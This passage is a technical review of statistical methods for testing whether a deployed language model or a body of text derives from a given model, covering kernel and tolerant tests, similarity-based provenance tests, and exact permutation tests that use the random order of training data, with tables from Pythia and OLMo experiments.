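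This null is also of little use to a developer looking for unauthorized derivatives. A fine-tuned copy of A and an unrelated model both differ from A, so with enough text the test will reject "same as A" for both, and the developer can't tell from a rejection which kind of model produced the text.

When customers have plenty of text, a test can flag trivial differences, because no two deployments are perfectly identical. Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on two types of graphics processor. At the 0.05 level, the kernel test rejected 14% of the time and the rank test 9%. The researchers still classed the deployments as equivalent because they counted only rejection rates above 50% as a real difference. Gao and colleagues found that the kernel test had little power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but other two-sample tests did so every time once the collections were large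 enough. According to *One Token Is Enough*, Cai and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmless randomness in how services run their models defeats simple comparisons of outputs.

Formatting can affect test results even more than arithmetic does. In Zhu and colleagues' audit of live services, the kernel test rejected one provider's Mistral model in 100% of trials. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%.

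A tester can allow for harmless differences by listing them in a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues listed two versions of the weights. Mei and colleagues listed 16 to 19 configurations for each model and type of request, covering temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties. Their test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. When the list omitted the penalty settings, the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time on short replies to one type of request. The list therefore has to be nearly complete, but a longer list generally reduces power, because the test rejects only if the data are inconsistent with every entry.

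### Tolerant testing

A more general remedy is to test whether P and Q are close enough rather than identical. The tester chooses two distances, ε₁ < ε₂. With high probability, a tolerant test must accept if P and Q are within ε₁ of each other and reject if they are at least ε₂ apart. In between, it may do either. The usual distance in this literature is twice the total variation.

Tolerance turns out to be expensive in the worst case. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, give a bound for a tester who knows the reference probabilities and has samples from the unknown source. Let k be the number of possible texts. When ε₁ is small and the reference distribution is fairly even, the number of samples that guarantees a correct answer at least four times in five is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

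k · (ε₁/ε₂²)² + k · ε₁/ε₂² + √k / ε₂²

If ε₁ is zero, only the last term remains, and the required number of samples grows with the square root of k. Any fixed positive tolerance adds terms proportional to k.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, reach a similar growth rate by ignoring texts beyond a certain length. They rely on an earlier theorem about telling distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, which takes about √k/ε² + k/log k samples. They haven't tried their procedure on a real language model, and the numbers make it clear why. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ε = 0.5 and all constants set to 1, the two terms come to:

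| Length of text | Possible texts (k) | Exact test (√k/ε²) | Extra for tolerance (k/log k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 900 | 4,600 |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 200,000 | 120 million |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | 45 million | 4 trillion |
| 50 tokens | 10²³⁵ | 10¹¹⁸ | 10²³² |

These guarantees must hold for every pair of distributions, including pairs that differ only slightly on each of the k texts. Real models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a substitute model tends to differ in ways that show up in a small sample. This is why the kernel test can work with 250 replies of 50 tokens.

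Canonne and colleagues also built a practical tool, Anubis, which needs about 2,000 samples. It groups texts by their probability under model A, then checks whether the suspect collection fills the groups in the same proportions as A's own output and whether texts repeat within groups as often as expected. The test tolerates some text from other sources, since it only has to determine whether most of the collection came from A or very little of it did.

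The researchers tested it on solutions to 164 programming problems, mixing output from the target model with output from another. The task was to decide whether none of the collection or at least 70% of it came from one of the models. With 500 samples per problem, the AUROC was 0.51–0.64, barely better than guessing in some cases. It rose to 0.81–0.89 with 1,000 samples and 0.88–0.99 with 2,000. These results are encouraging for telling apart models from different developers, but the experiments don't cover quantized copies, which differ much less from the original model.

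A customer who doesn't need a formal guarantee can estimate the discrepancy and compare it with familiar ones, as Gao and colleagues did with Perplexity and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rounding error is unlikely to explain a discrepancy as large as the one between the advertised model and a completely different model.

### Similarity as evidence of descent

Fine-tuning changes a model, but the result should still resemble the original more than unrelated models do. Nikolic and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2025. As Kuditipudi and colleagues describe it, the test counts how often two models produce matching tokens on the same prompts and compares the result with the scores of a set of reference models. An unusually high score is evidence that one model was derived from the other.

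Kuditipudi and colleagues found a case in which this goes badly wrong. Pythia is a family of open research models, and two of its members, Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 1.4B-deduped, come from separate training runs. The runs used nearly the same data, except that the second used a version with duplicates removed. Neither model descends from the other. Their similarities to Pythia 1.4B were as follows:

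| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Derived from it? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reference models from other families | No | 0.49–0.65 |
| Fine-tune on software documentation | Yes | 0.771 |
| Pythia 1.4B-deduped | No | 0.798 |
| Another fine-tune | Yes | 0.821 |

The ten reference scores have a mean of 0.584 and a standard deviation of 0.048, so the deduped model lies 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The resulting p-value is 0.0000096, even though the conclusion it supports is false. The same calculation gives the genuine fine-tune on software documentation a p-value of about 0.0001, so the test provides stronger evidence for the false conclusion than for the true one.

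The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the deduped model's score would be very surprising if it came from a bell curve fitted to the ten references. None of those references shared Pythia's training data and developer, so the test could not distinguish a model descended from Pythia from one that only shared its data and developer. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Without it, ten references can show at most that the suspect scored higher than all of them, which would happen one time in eleven if the suspect were just another draw from the same group.

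One counterexample isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur. The prompts in this experiment came from the Pile, the dataset used to train both Pythia models, which may have increased their similarity. Kuditipudi and colleagues point to a similar problem in results by Jin and colleagues, whose method uses specially crafted prompts. Versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B, which Kuditipudi and colleagues count as independent, resembled each other more than version 0.1 resembled any of its own fine-tunes. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues uses the random order of the training data, which gives exact p-values even when two models learned from the same texts.

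Adding the suspect's close relatives to the references would help if the tester knew which models they were. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of possible ancestors and try to identify all the real ones. Their null hypothesis is that every model in the pool is equally distant from the suspect. The test statistic is how far the closest candidate's distance falls below the pool's average, in standard errors. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the tester moves the closest candidate from the pool to the list of ancestors, then repeats the test on the remaining candidates until it no longer rejects.

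Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the list will include every true ancestor with at least the chosen probability. In an experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list was complete 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. There was roughly one wrongly named model for every six or seven lists.

The guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor, but someone facing an accusation cares about the chance of a false one. Unrelated models are rarely equally distant from a suspect. The ten references in the Pythia experiment ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and with enough prompts the procedure would reject the null and name the closest, Microsoft's Phi-2, as an ancestor of Pythia. A separate theorem guarantees that the list will contain only true ancestors if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than any unrelated model is, but models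 trained on the same data can violate that condition.

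## Exact tests from the random order of training data

The two Pythia 1.4B models that produced a misleading result in the similarity test were trained on nearly the same texts, but in different random orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues used that difference to build a test of whether the suspected model gives higher probabilities to examples that came later in model A's training. The null hypothesis is that the suspected model is independent of A's training run. This holds even for a rival trained on exactly the same documents, provided that its developer shuffled them separately.

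The new test gives the correct result in the Pythia case. Against the training order of Pythia 1.4B, the p-value is 0.96 for the deduped model and 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the fine-tune on software documentation.

### How order leaves a trace

Each training step adjusts a language model's weights to make a batch of examples slightly more probable. Adjustments for later batches partly undo this. Kuditipudi and colleagues call the result palimpsestic memorization, after parchments on which erased writing remains faintly visible beneath newer text.

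*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), by a co-author of the test, describes an experiment in which Jing Huang inserted a new passage into the training of OLMo 2 7B. The model's loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. In a baseline run it stayed near 2.74. The same pattern appears across whole batches. A model saved at step 80,000 had its lowest loss on a batch from step 75,000, followed by batches from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000, and its highest loss on a batch from step 100,000, which it hadn't reached. A model trained on a different sequence of batches showed no such ordering.

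The original Pythia paper (2023) did not find the effect, finding instead that memorized sequences were spread evenly through training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a null result that later work with better methods overturned. Potts suspects that the original criterion, verbatim reproduction, was too strict to show a gradual effect. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages at chosen stages of training. Models forgot the early ones if they weren't repeated later, and memorized more when all the passages came in the last quarter. *Fresh in memory* (2025) gives evidence from a model's internal activations. After the model was fine-tuned on several datasets in sequence, each about different entities, its activations for those entities lined up in order of how recently it had trained on them.

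Later examples aren't always remembered best, though. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured finished models' losses on their own training batches. In one run, the developers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the finished model had its lowest loss on batches from before the cut. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that a large fraction of verbatim memorization in Pythia happens very early in training. These patterns can weaken a test that looks for a steady upward trend, but they can't produce extra false positives, because the p-value doesn't depend on any assumption about how models memorize.

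### Why the p-value is exact

Suppose a developer trained a model on four passages in the random order W, X, Y, Z. A suspected model gives W the lowest probability, then X, Y and Z in increasing order, which matches the training order perfectly. If the suspected model has no connection with the training run, all 24 possible training orders were equally likely regardless of the probabilities it assigns, so the chance of a perfect match is 1/24, or about 0.042. This holds even if Z is a nursery rhyme and W is computer code, because the shuffle was equally likely to put the code last.

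A real training run has too many possible orders to list, so the test samples random ones, as the kernel test does when it shuffles its labels. The developer starts from the training transcript, which lists each example and the step at which it appeared, and computes a statistic that should be large if the suspected model reflects the training order. The developer then shuffles the steps among the examples m times, recomputing the statistic each time. To get the p-value, the developer counts how many of the m shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, adds 1, and divides by m + 1.

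The validity of this p-value rests on exchangeability, which means that swapping the real order with any of the shuffled ones leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds if the developer shuffled the data properly. A suspected model that is independent of the real order has no way to favor it over the artificial ones, so the real statistic is equally likely to rank anywhere among the m + 1 values. With ties broken at random, the p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(m+1), 2/(m+1) and so on up to 1. With 999 shuffles, a true null gives a p-value of 0.001 exactly one time in a thousand. (The formula in the paper's pseudocode leaves out the added 1 and can return zero, which the paper's own theorem rules out.)

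The randomness comes from the developer's shuffle, so the test can treat the contents of the dataset as fixed. The false-positive guarantee also holds for any test statistic, though a badly chosen one reduces the test's power.

The test requires that the training data was actually shuffled. Many developers train in phases and save high-quality text for the end. If that text is easier to predict, an unrelated model will also give it higher probabilities, and a test that shuffled steps across phases could wrongly reject the null. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore apply the test within a single shuffled phase. Because the full transcript may contain billions of examples, they use a random sample of it, which is still in random order.

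A rejection is evidence of a link to a particular training order, but it does not distinguish between models trained in that order. The tests use one transcript for all sizes of the standard Pythia models, and the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models all match it. A developer who trains several models in the same order would need other evidence to tell which one the suspect copied.

### The correlation and how it scales

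In the query setting, the developer asks how probable each sampled training example is under the suspected model and compares the answers with the training steps. The statistic is the Spearman rank correlation,

ρ( log S(xᵢ), tᵢ )

where S(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspected model gives to example xᵢ, and tᵢ is the example's training step. Spearman's method replaces both lists with ranks before computing an ordinary correlation, so a few extremely predictable passages can't dominate the result. For a derivative of A the correlation should be positive, and for an independent model it should be close to zero.

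With this statistic there is no need to run the shuffles. If the null is true and n is the number of examples, then

ρ · √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom to a very good approximation. The t-distribution is almost a bell curve when n is large, and the correlations are small, so the z-score is roughly

z ≈ ρ√n

This shortcut allows p-values far below 1/(m+1) for any number of shuffles that a computer could actually carry out.

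Kuditipudi and colleagues report typical correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.01, a z-score of 5 (a p-value of about 0.0000003) requires 250,000 sequences (√n = 500), or 16 million tokens at 64 tokens per sequence. At a correlation of 0.1, the test needs only 2,500 sequences, or 160,000 tokens. These counts refer to tokens from A's training data that the suspected model must score, not text it has written.

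The correlations below show how strong the trace is in real models. They come from solving the same formula for ρ, using the reported p-values and sample sizes. The last column applies the usual standard of 90% power at the 0.001 level, which requires a typical z-score of 4.37.

| Model tested on its own training order | Sequences used | P-value | Implied correlation | Tokens for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
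| Pythia 12B-deduped | 100,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ | 0.085 | 170,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B-deduped | 100,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹³⁵ | 0.078 | 200,000 |
| Pythia 1.4B-deduped | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.031 | 1.3 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.008 | 20 million |

The paper's main text gives the Pythia sample as 100,000 tokens, but the appendix gives it as 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The appendix must be right, because with 100,000 tokens the correlation for the 6.9B model would have to be about 0.6.

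The test needs a hundred times as many tokens for OLMo 2 7B as for Pythia 6.9B, though the models are about the same size. One likely reason is the amount of training data. The datasets in the study range from 300 billion tokens for Pythia to 4 trillion, and Bergsma and colleagues found, in models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, that the dip in loss on well-remembered batches gets shallower as the number of training tokens per parameter rises. Within the Pythia family, larger models show a stronger trace, so it isn't clear whether the trace would be stronger or weaker in a much larger model trained on much more data.

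### Subtracting a reference model

Most of the variation in the suspected model's scores has nothing to do with training order. A nursery rhyme is easier to predict than a table of chemical data whenever it appears. The developer can remove much of this variation by subtracting the log-probabilities from a reference model R:

ρ( log S(xᵢ) − log R(xᵢ), tᵢ )

The reference must be independent of A's training order. If the subtraction removes 90% of the variance without changing the order effect, the correlation ρ rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The test then needs a tenth as many examples, because the number required scales as 1/ρ². Kuditipudi and colleagues report a reduction of about this size.

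They also compared references for Pythia 6.9B-deduped:

| Reference model | P-value with 4 million tokens | P-value with 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.21 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.00003 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.013 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.0012 |
| Average of 11 Pythia models | 0.0004 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.008 |

The paper doesn't say how long the sequences in this comparison were, so the p-values are useful mainly for ranking the references. The best reference was a model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Llama 3 8B, a capable model from another developer, was much less useful than Pythia 1.4B. Averaging the 11 models didn't help either, perhaps because four of them were trained in the same order as the suspect model, so subtracting them would remove some of the signal.

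Few developers will have an ideal reference, since it requires training a second large model on the same data in a different order. An earlier or later release may work instead. One test of OLMo 7B used a newer OLMo release as the reference.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from the OLMo family, most of them made by outside developers. Methods of deriving the models included supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. In 34 of the 41 cases, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸. (The abstract reports six exceptions, but the tables show seven.) For some Pythia models, the p-value is the smallest of three, one for each pass through the data and one for both together. Multiplying it by three corrects for choosing the smallest and matters little for p-values this small.

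The negative controls were six models trained on data in neither of Pythia's two orders. Their p-values ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. One of the six was a Pythia 6.9B model with a different random seed, so the test found no significant evidence of dependence even for a very closely related model.

Four of the exceptions were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. One still had a p-value of 0.000005, but the other three had p-values from 0.03 to 0.6. Those three had losses of 4.5 to 5.6 on the original training data, compared with about 3 for their base models, which means perplexity rose from about 20 to between 90 and 270. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection only by becoming much worse. That is probably true for general use, but someone who wants a chatbot for a narrow purpose may not care how well it predicts ordinary web text.

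The other three exceptions came from the OLMo family and had p-values between 0.0000001 and 0.00002, which would be strong evidence in most settings. For two of them, the researchers had the training order only for the first epoch (pass through the data), and the models had since been trained much further.

The order of an early epoch can remain detectable long after that epoch ends. OLMo 7B trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first epoch, yet 64 million query tokens were enough to detect the first epoch's order with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later OLMo version that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, 256 million query tokens gave a p-value below 0.0001. In a separate experiment, tiny models trained on 50,000 short stories, reshuffled each epoch, usually showed clear traces of the last four or five orders after ten epochs.

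### A mislabelled model

One test result contradicted a model's documentation. Pythia 2.8B-deduped is labeled as trained on the deduplicated version of the dataset, but its p-value was 0.91 against that version's training order and 10⁻⁶⁰ against the standard version's. Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded that the label was probably wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had already left out the 2.8B models because the saved checkpoints didn't seem to match the data order.

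*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a report on a personal website, describes an attempt to settle the question by retraining. With help from the organization that made Pythia, its author resumed training from the published starting weights, once on each version of the data, and compared the results with the published checkpoints. The standard data gave a closer match in every setup where both were tested. In the closest reproduction, the distance to the published weights was 2.36 with the standard data and 2.63 with the deduplicated data. As a control, the author repeated the experiment with Pythia 70M-deduped, whose label nobody had questioned, and the deduplicated data gave the closer match.

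The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive", since none of the runs reproduced the published weights exactly. The author also found that the files for the standard 2.8B model were copies or near-copies of those for the supposedly deduplicated model, which would explain why the two models had almost the same p-value against the standard order. One line of evidence uses only probabilities and the other only weights, so their agreement makes a labelling error very likely.

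### Services that return only text

When a service returns no probabilities, the tester can estimate them by sampling here too. In an experiment with OLMo 7B, the researchers took three million training passages, gave the model the first 16 tokens of each, and sampled the next token. The estimated probability is the share of samples that match the token in the training data.

With one sample per passage, this estimate is always 0 or 1, but its rank correlation with the true log-probability was still 0.71, and the test gave a p-value of 0.00016. Four samples per passage raised the correlation to 0.85 and lowered the p-value to 0.0000006. Sixteen raised the correlation to 0.92, but the p-value was higher than with four, at 0.000006, presumably by chance. Extra samples for the same passages are therefore of limited use. The method assumes that the service will continue an arbitrary passage,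 but a chat product may comment on it instead.

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate the cost of a full test from OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. They assume that 64 million tokens, split into eight million sequences of eight tokens, will usually bring the p-value below 0.001. Scoring a sequence takes seven requests, one for each token after the first. The input and output tokens cost $89.60 each, for a total of $179.20.

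The price is low, but the plan involves 56 million requests, which a provider with something to hide could easily notice or block. Scoring is much easier when the suspected model's weights are public. A single high-end GPU takes about 75 minutes to score a million 64-token sequences with a 6.9B model.

### The need for the training transcript

The main practical objection is that the test requires the training transcript. Few companies publish their training data, partly because of copyright claims and competition, so outsiders usually can't run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues reply that a developer can still use the test internally and, to convince a third party, could disclose only part of the transcript, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The test remains valid on such a subset because the shuffle put those articles in random order too.

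The test provides less evidence when fewer training sequences are disclosed. At the correlations in the table above, an outside examiner would need about 3,000 sequences for Pythia 6.9B-deduped and about 320,000 for OLMo 2 7B.

The examiner also has to trust that the disclosed order is the real one. A dishonest accuser could query the suspected model first, sort some documents by the probabilities it gives them, and present the result as a training order. The test would then give a tiny but meaningless p-value. A developer could rule this out by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the order when it releases its own model, before there is a suspected model to query.

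*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares the two models' weights directly, so it doesn't need training data. It measures structure that models share only if they descend from the same initial weights, and compares the score with an empirically calibrated null. The models must have the same number of layers and the same width. The verifier also needs both models' weights, so the test suits disputes over published models but can't be used when the suspect offers only a chat service. It also lacks the exact guarantee, which depends on knowing how the developer shuffled the data.

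Neither method is much help in detecting distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on A's output. *Training Leaves Traces* classes a student model trained from scratch as unrelated to its teacher. In pilot experiments that Potts describes, the order test detected a signal only when the distillation set was very large, possibly as large as A's own training data. Both methods would therefore probably miss a company that copies a competitor's model through its public service.

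Potts also asks whether someone could cheaply erase the trace by editing the weights of a stolen model. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, changing a small set of parameters in Pythia removed verbatim memorization, which suggests that the question is worth investigating. But the order test relies on much smaller differences in probability across hundreds of thousands of passages, and these may survive edits that stop a model from reciting text.

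## Testing a text alone against the training order

The order test in the query setting requires the suspected model to score passages from A's training data, so a developer who has only an account's old posts can't run it. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for this text-only setting, both of which still rely on the shuffled order of A's training data. The null hypothesis is that the text is independent of the order in which A saw its training examples.

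The partition test checks whether wording in the text turns up more often in late training batches than in early ones, and it needs millions of tokens. The reshuffling test compares the text's probability under A with its probability under copies of A that finished training on the data in a different order. It can give low p-values with a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat part of the training many times.

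### The partition test

The developer first divides the training data into consecutive parts. In the experiments, each part is a single batch. For the Pythia models, a batch is 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, according to *Pythia* (2023). The developer then builds an index for looking up which batches contain a given short run of tokens.

To score a text, the software looks up a run of eight tokens. If no batch contains all eight, it tries seven, and so on down to one. Suppose the text includes "the ferry to the island leaves at noon". If no indexed batch has the whole phrase, but batches 20,000 and 90,000 both have "the ferry to the island", each gets one match. The software repeats this throughout the text and adds up the matches for each batch. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between these totals and the batches' positions in the training order.

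Most matches are coincidences, since people and unrelated models use common phrases too. But a model gives slightly higher probability to wording it read recently, so text from A should match late batches a little more often. Potts calls simple counts a throwback to older notions of verbatim memorization. Kuditipudi and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the counts with the text's likelihood under a small statistical model of each part, but their experiments mainly use counts.

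The permutation argument from the query setting also applies here, so the p-value is valid for a text of any length or style. With 100,000 batches, the z-score is about 316 times the correlation.

The index for Pythia is large but manageable. Kuditipudi and colleagues indexed 192 of the 1,024 sequences (18.75%) in each of the first 100,000 batches, which took 258 gigabytes. A full index would take about 1.4 terabytes. Once they had built their index, testing 12.8 million tokens took about a minute. Newer models train on much more data. For OLMo 3, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) used a 52-terabyte index of about six trillion training tokens.

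### Millions of tokens for one low p-value

The main experiment used Pythia 6.9B-deduped after 100,000 training steps. The researchers prompted it with 16-token extracts from the Pile and collected 800,000 short continuations, totaling 25.6 million tokens. For each text length, they ran ten trials, each using a random sample of these continuations.

| Tokens of text | Median p-value | Middle half of trials |
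|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.30 | 0.086–0.54 |
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.012–0.053 |
| 3.2 million | 0.022 | 0.0037–0.11 |
| 6.4 million | 0.0020 | 0.0011–0.0040 |
| 12.8 million | 0.00063 | 0.000082–0.0013 |
| 19.2 million | 0.00026 | 0.00014–0.00030 |

The table doesn't support the statement in Kuditipudi and colleagues' abstract that high power requires "several hundred thousand" tokens. At 640,000 tokens, more than three quarters of the trials missed the 0.05 threshold. At 1.28 million, most trials fell below 0.05, but the middle half all stayed well above 0.001. The median doesn't drop below 0.001 until somewhere between 6.4 and 12.8 million tokens. Even at 12.8 million, which is about 250,000 social media posts of 50 tokens each, at least a quarter of the trials missed that level. The researchers conclude that the test is infeasible for short snippets such as posts.

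The real spread is probably wider than the table shows. All ten trials drew on the same pool of text and the same training order, so the table doesn't include the variation that would come from changing either.

### Why extra text helps less and less

If every token added independent evidence, the z-score would grow with the square root of the text's length. The next table shows what that rule would predict, starting from the median at 1.28 million tokens. The z-scores and both sets of predictions are calculated from the published medians and do not appear in the paper.

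| Tokens of text | Observed z-score | Observed p-value | P-value under square-root growth | P-value under a levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| 1.28 million | 2.0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 3.2 million | 2.0 | 0.022 | 0.00097 | 0.0087 |
| 6.4 million | 2.9 | 0.0020 | 0.000006 | 0.0020 |
| 12.8 million | 3.2 | 0.00063 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00050 |
| 19.2 million | 3.5 | 0.00026 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00026 |

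At 19.2 million tokens, the square-root rule predicts a p-value ten orders of magnitude smaller than the observed one, but this gap depends on the starting point. The median p-value at 640,000 tokens is so high that square-root growth from there would give 0.002 at 19.2 million, which is larger than the observed value. That median is also very noisy, with the middle half of the p-values running from 0.086 to 0.54. The evidence for slow growth therefore comes from the range above about a million tokens. For example, the rule predicts that tripling the text from 6.4 to 19.2 million tokens would raise the z-score from 2.9 to 5.0, but it reached only 3.5.

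Kuditipudi and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. A plausible explanation, inferred from their figures, is that the test computes a correlation across batches, and there are always 100,000 of them however much text the tester collects. The batches' match totals vary for two reasons unrelated to training order. Some of the variation comes from chance in what the text contains, which averages out as the text gets longer. The rest comes from differences between the batches, which more text doesn't reduce. A batch full of licence notices and stock phrases will match almost any text more often than a batch full of chemical formulas.

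So the correlation should rise at first, as sampling noise shrinks, and then level off. The z-score would follow

z(n) = z_max · √( n / (n + n₀) )

where n is the number of tokens and n₀ is the length at which the two kinds of variation are equal. For short texts this is square-root growth. For very long ones, z stays at z_max. Choosing the two constants to match the medians at 6.4 and 19.2 million tokens gives n₀ ≈ 5.6 million and z_max ≈ 4.0, and the resulting curve falls within the middle half of the trials at all six lengths. If it is right, no amount of text from this checkpoint would bring the typical p-value much below 0.00004 with the same index.

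Some of the levelling-off could also come from how the researchers drew their trials. Drawing 19.2 million tokens with replacement from a pool of 25.6 million repeats many continuations, so the sampling noise is about the same as that of 11 million fresh tokens. If this were the only cause, the z-score would have risen from 2.0 at 1.28 million tokens to 5.9 at 19.2 million. Projecting from the z-score at 6.4 million tokens instead gives 4.2. Both are above the observed 3.5, but the gap between 4.2 and 3.5 is small enough that chance in the shared pool could explain it.

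Testing new text or building a fuller index would help separate the two explanations. If the limit comes mostly from which sequences were sampled for each batch's index, indexing all 1,024 sequences instead of 192 should cut the sampling variance about fivefold and raise the maximum z-score from 4 to about 9. The full index would take 1.4 terabytes, so this experiment would be easy to run.

Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using the partition test to estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from A. A ceiling would matter for this use. The platform would provide plenty of tokens, but if only a tenth of its text came from A, the recency effect in the match totals would be a tenth as strong, while the differences between batches would stay about the same. The maximum z-score with the current index would then be about 0.4, far too low to detect anything. Even if half the text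 came from A, the typical p-value would not fall much below 0.02.

### Further training and low temperature

The researchers also tested text from later Pythia checkpoints against the order of the first 100,000 batches, treating the extra training as if it were fine-tuning. The median p-values rose quickly:

| Training step of the model that wrote the text | 1.28 million tokens | 6.4 million tokens | 19.2 million tokens |
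|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.0020 | 0.00026 |
| 110,000 | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 120,000 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 130,000 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 143,000 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The p-values still fall with more text after 30,000 extra steps, and Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude from this that the test withstands a substantial amount of fine-tuning. But no median p-value after step 100,000 gets below 0.04, so the partition test has little power against any of these later models at the strict significance levels an accusation would require.

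Ten thousand steps is about 21 billion tokens, much more than most fine-tuning uses, so this is a severe test. It also differs from fine-tuning because the last 48,000 steps, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, are a second pass through the same documents. A document from an early batch may have appeared again at step 105,000, which would make its effect on the model look recent. Training on unrelated text would weaken the evidence of the original order without scrambling it, so a model fine-tuned for the same number of steps might be somewhat easier to detect.

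The training order remains easy to detect in the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the query test on the 6.9B model saved at step 140,000, using only the order of the first 70,000 steps. With 40,000 passages of 64 tokens, or 2.6 million tokens, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Very little of this trace appears in the text the model writes.

Other measurements suggest that this is because reading a phrase once makes a model only slightly more likely to write it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the final 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which one of each pair went into the training data. For documents new to the model, one reading raised the average log-probability by 0.022 nats per token relative to the partner left out,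 which multiplies the probability of an eight-token phrase by about 1.2. The difference between an early reading and a late one is smaller still. The query test measures this difference directly on any passage, but with the text alone, the tester has to wait for the model to produce the passage.

Long verbatim matches are rarer than one might expect and often less informative about training order. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* traced 200,000 generations from three open models back to their training data. When the models wrote without a prompt, the training text they reproduced was mostly duplicated boilerplate. Matching a notice that appears in thousands of batches gives almost no information about training order.

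Low sampling temperature makes the test weaker, especially when the model writes without a prompt. The texts then resemble one another, so the collection has a smaller effective sample size than its token count suggests. Someone who runs a copied model at low temperature, for example to get more consistent answers, would unintentionally make it harder to detect by this method.

### The reshuffling test

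The reshuffling test needs much less text because it uses the probability of every token, whether or not the text repeats anything from the training data. The developer carries it out in four steps:

1. Take a copy of A saved shortly before the end of training.
2. Shuffle the remaining training data into a new order and finish the training run on it. Repeat this with fresh shuffles to get k retrained copies.
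3. Compute the average log-probability per token that A gives to the suspect text, and do the same for each copy.
4. Subtract the mean of the copies' scores from A's score, and divide by the standard deviation of the copies' scores.

In symbols, with L for the average log-probability and s for the standard deviation among the copies, the statistic is

z = ( L(A) − mean of L(copies) ) / s

A and the copies have the same design and were trained on the same documents in different orders. If the text is independent of A's training order, A is one more shuffle and should score no higher on average than the others. If A generated the text, it should score higher on average. A's expected advantage over a copy C is the KL divergence D(A‖C) per token, which is positive whenever the two models' distributions differ.

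The test therefore works even if late examples leave no stronger trace than early ones, as can happen at the end of training. In the OLMo 2 1B stage that Banaei and colleagues reran, the developers lowered the learning rate steadily to zero. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an initial effect of 0.084 nats per token, of which 21% survived to the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.022, but 82% of it survived. About 0.018 nats remained in both cases, so the finished model showed almost no trend with training order. A partition test confined to that stage would have very little to detect, but two models trained on different shuffles of the stage would still differ.

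The copies need to be trained on the same documents as A, which the exact permutation argument also requires. Banaei and colleagues compared two official runs of the same stage that differed only in data order. On documents that neither run had seen, the average log-probabilities differed by just 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 between documents. When they instead replaced 0.135% of the tokens, mostly with arXiv papers, the model's log-probability for other arXiv papers it had never seen rose by 0.042 nats per token. If a developer trained the copies on slightly different data from A, a scientific text by anyone might therefore appear to come from A.

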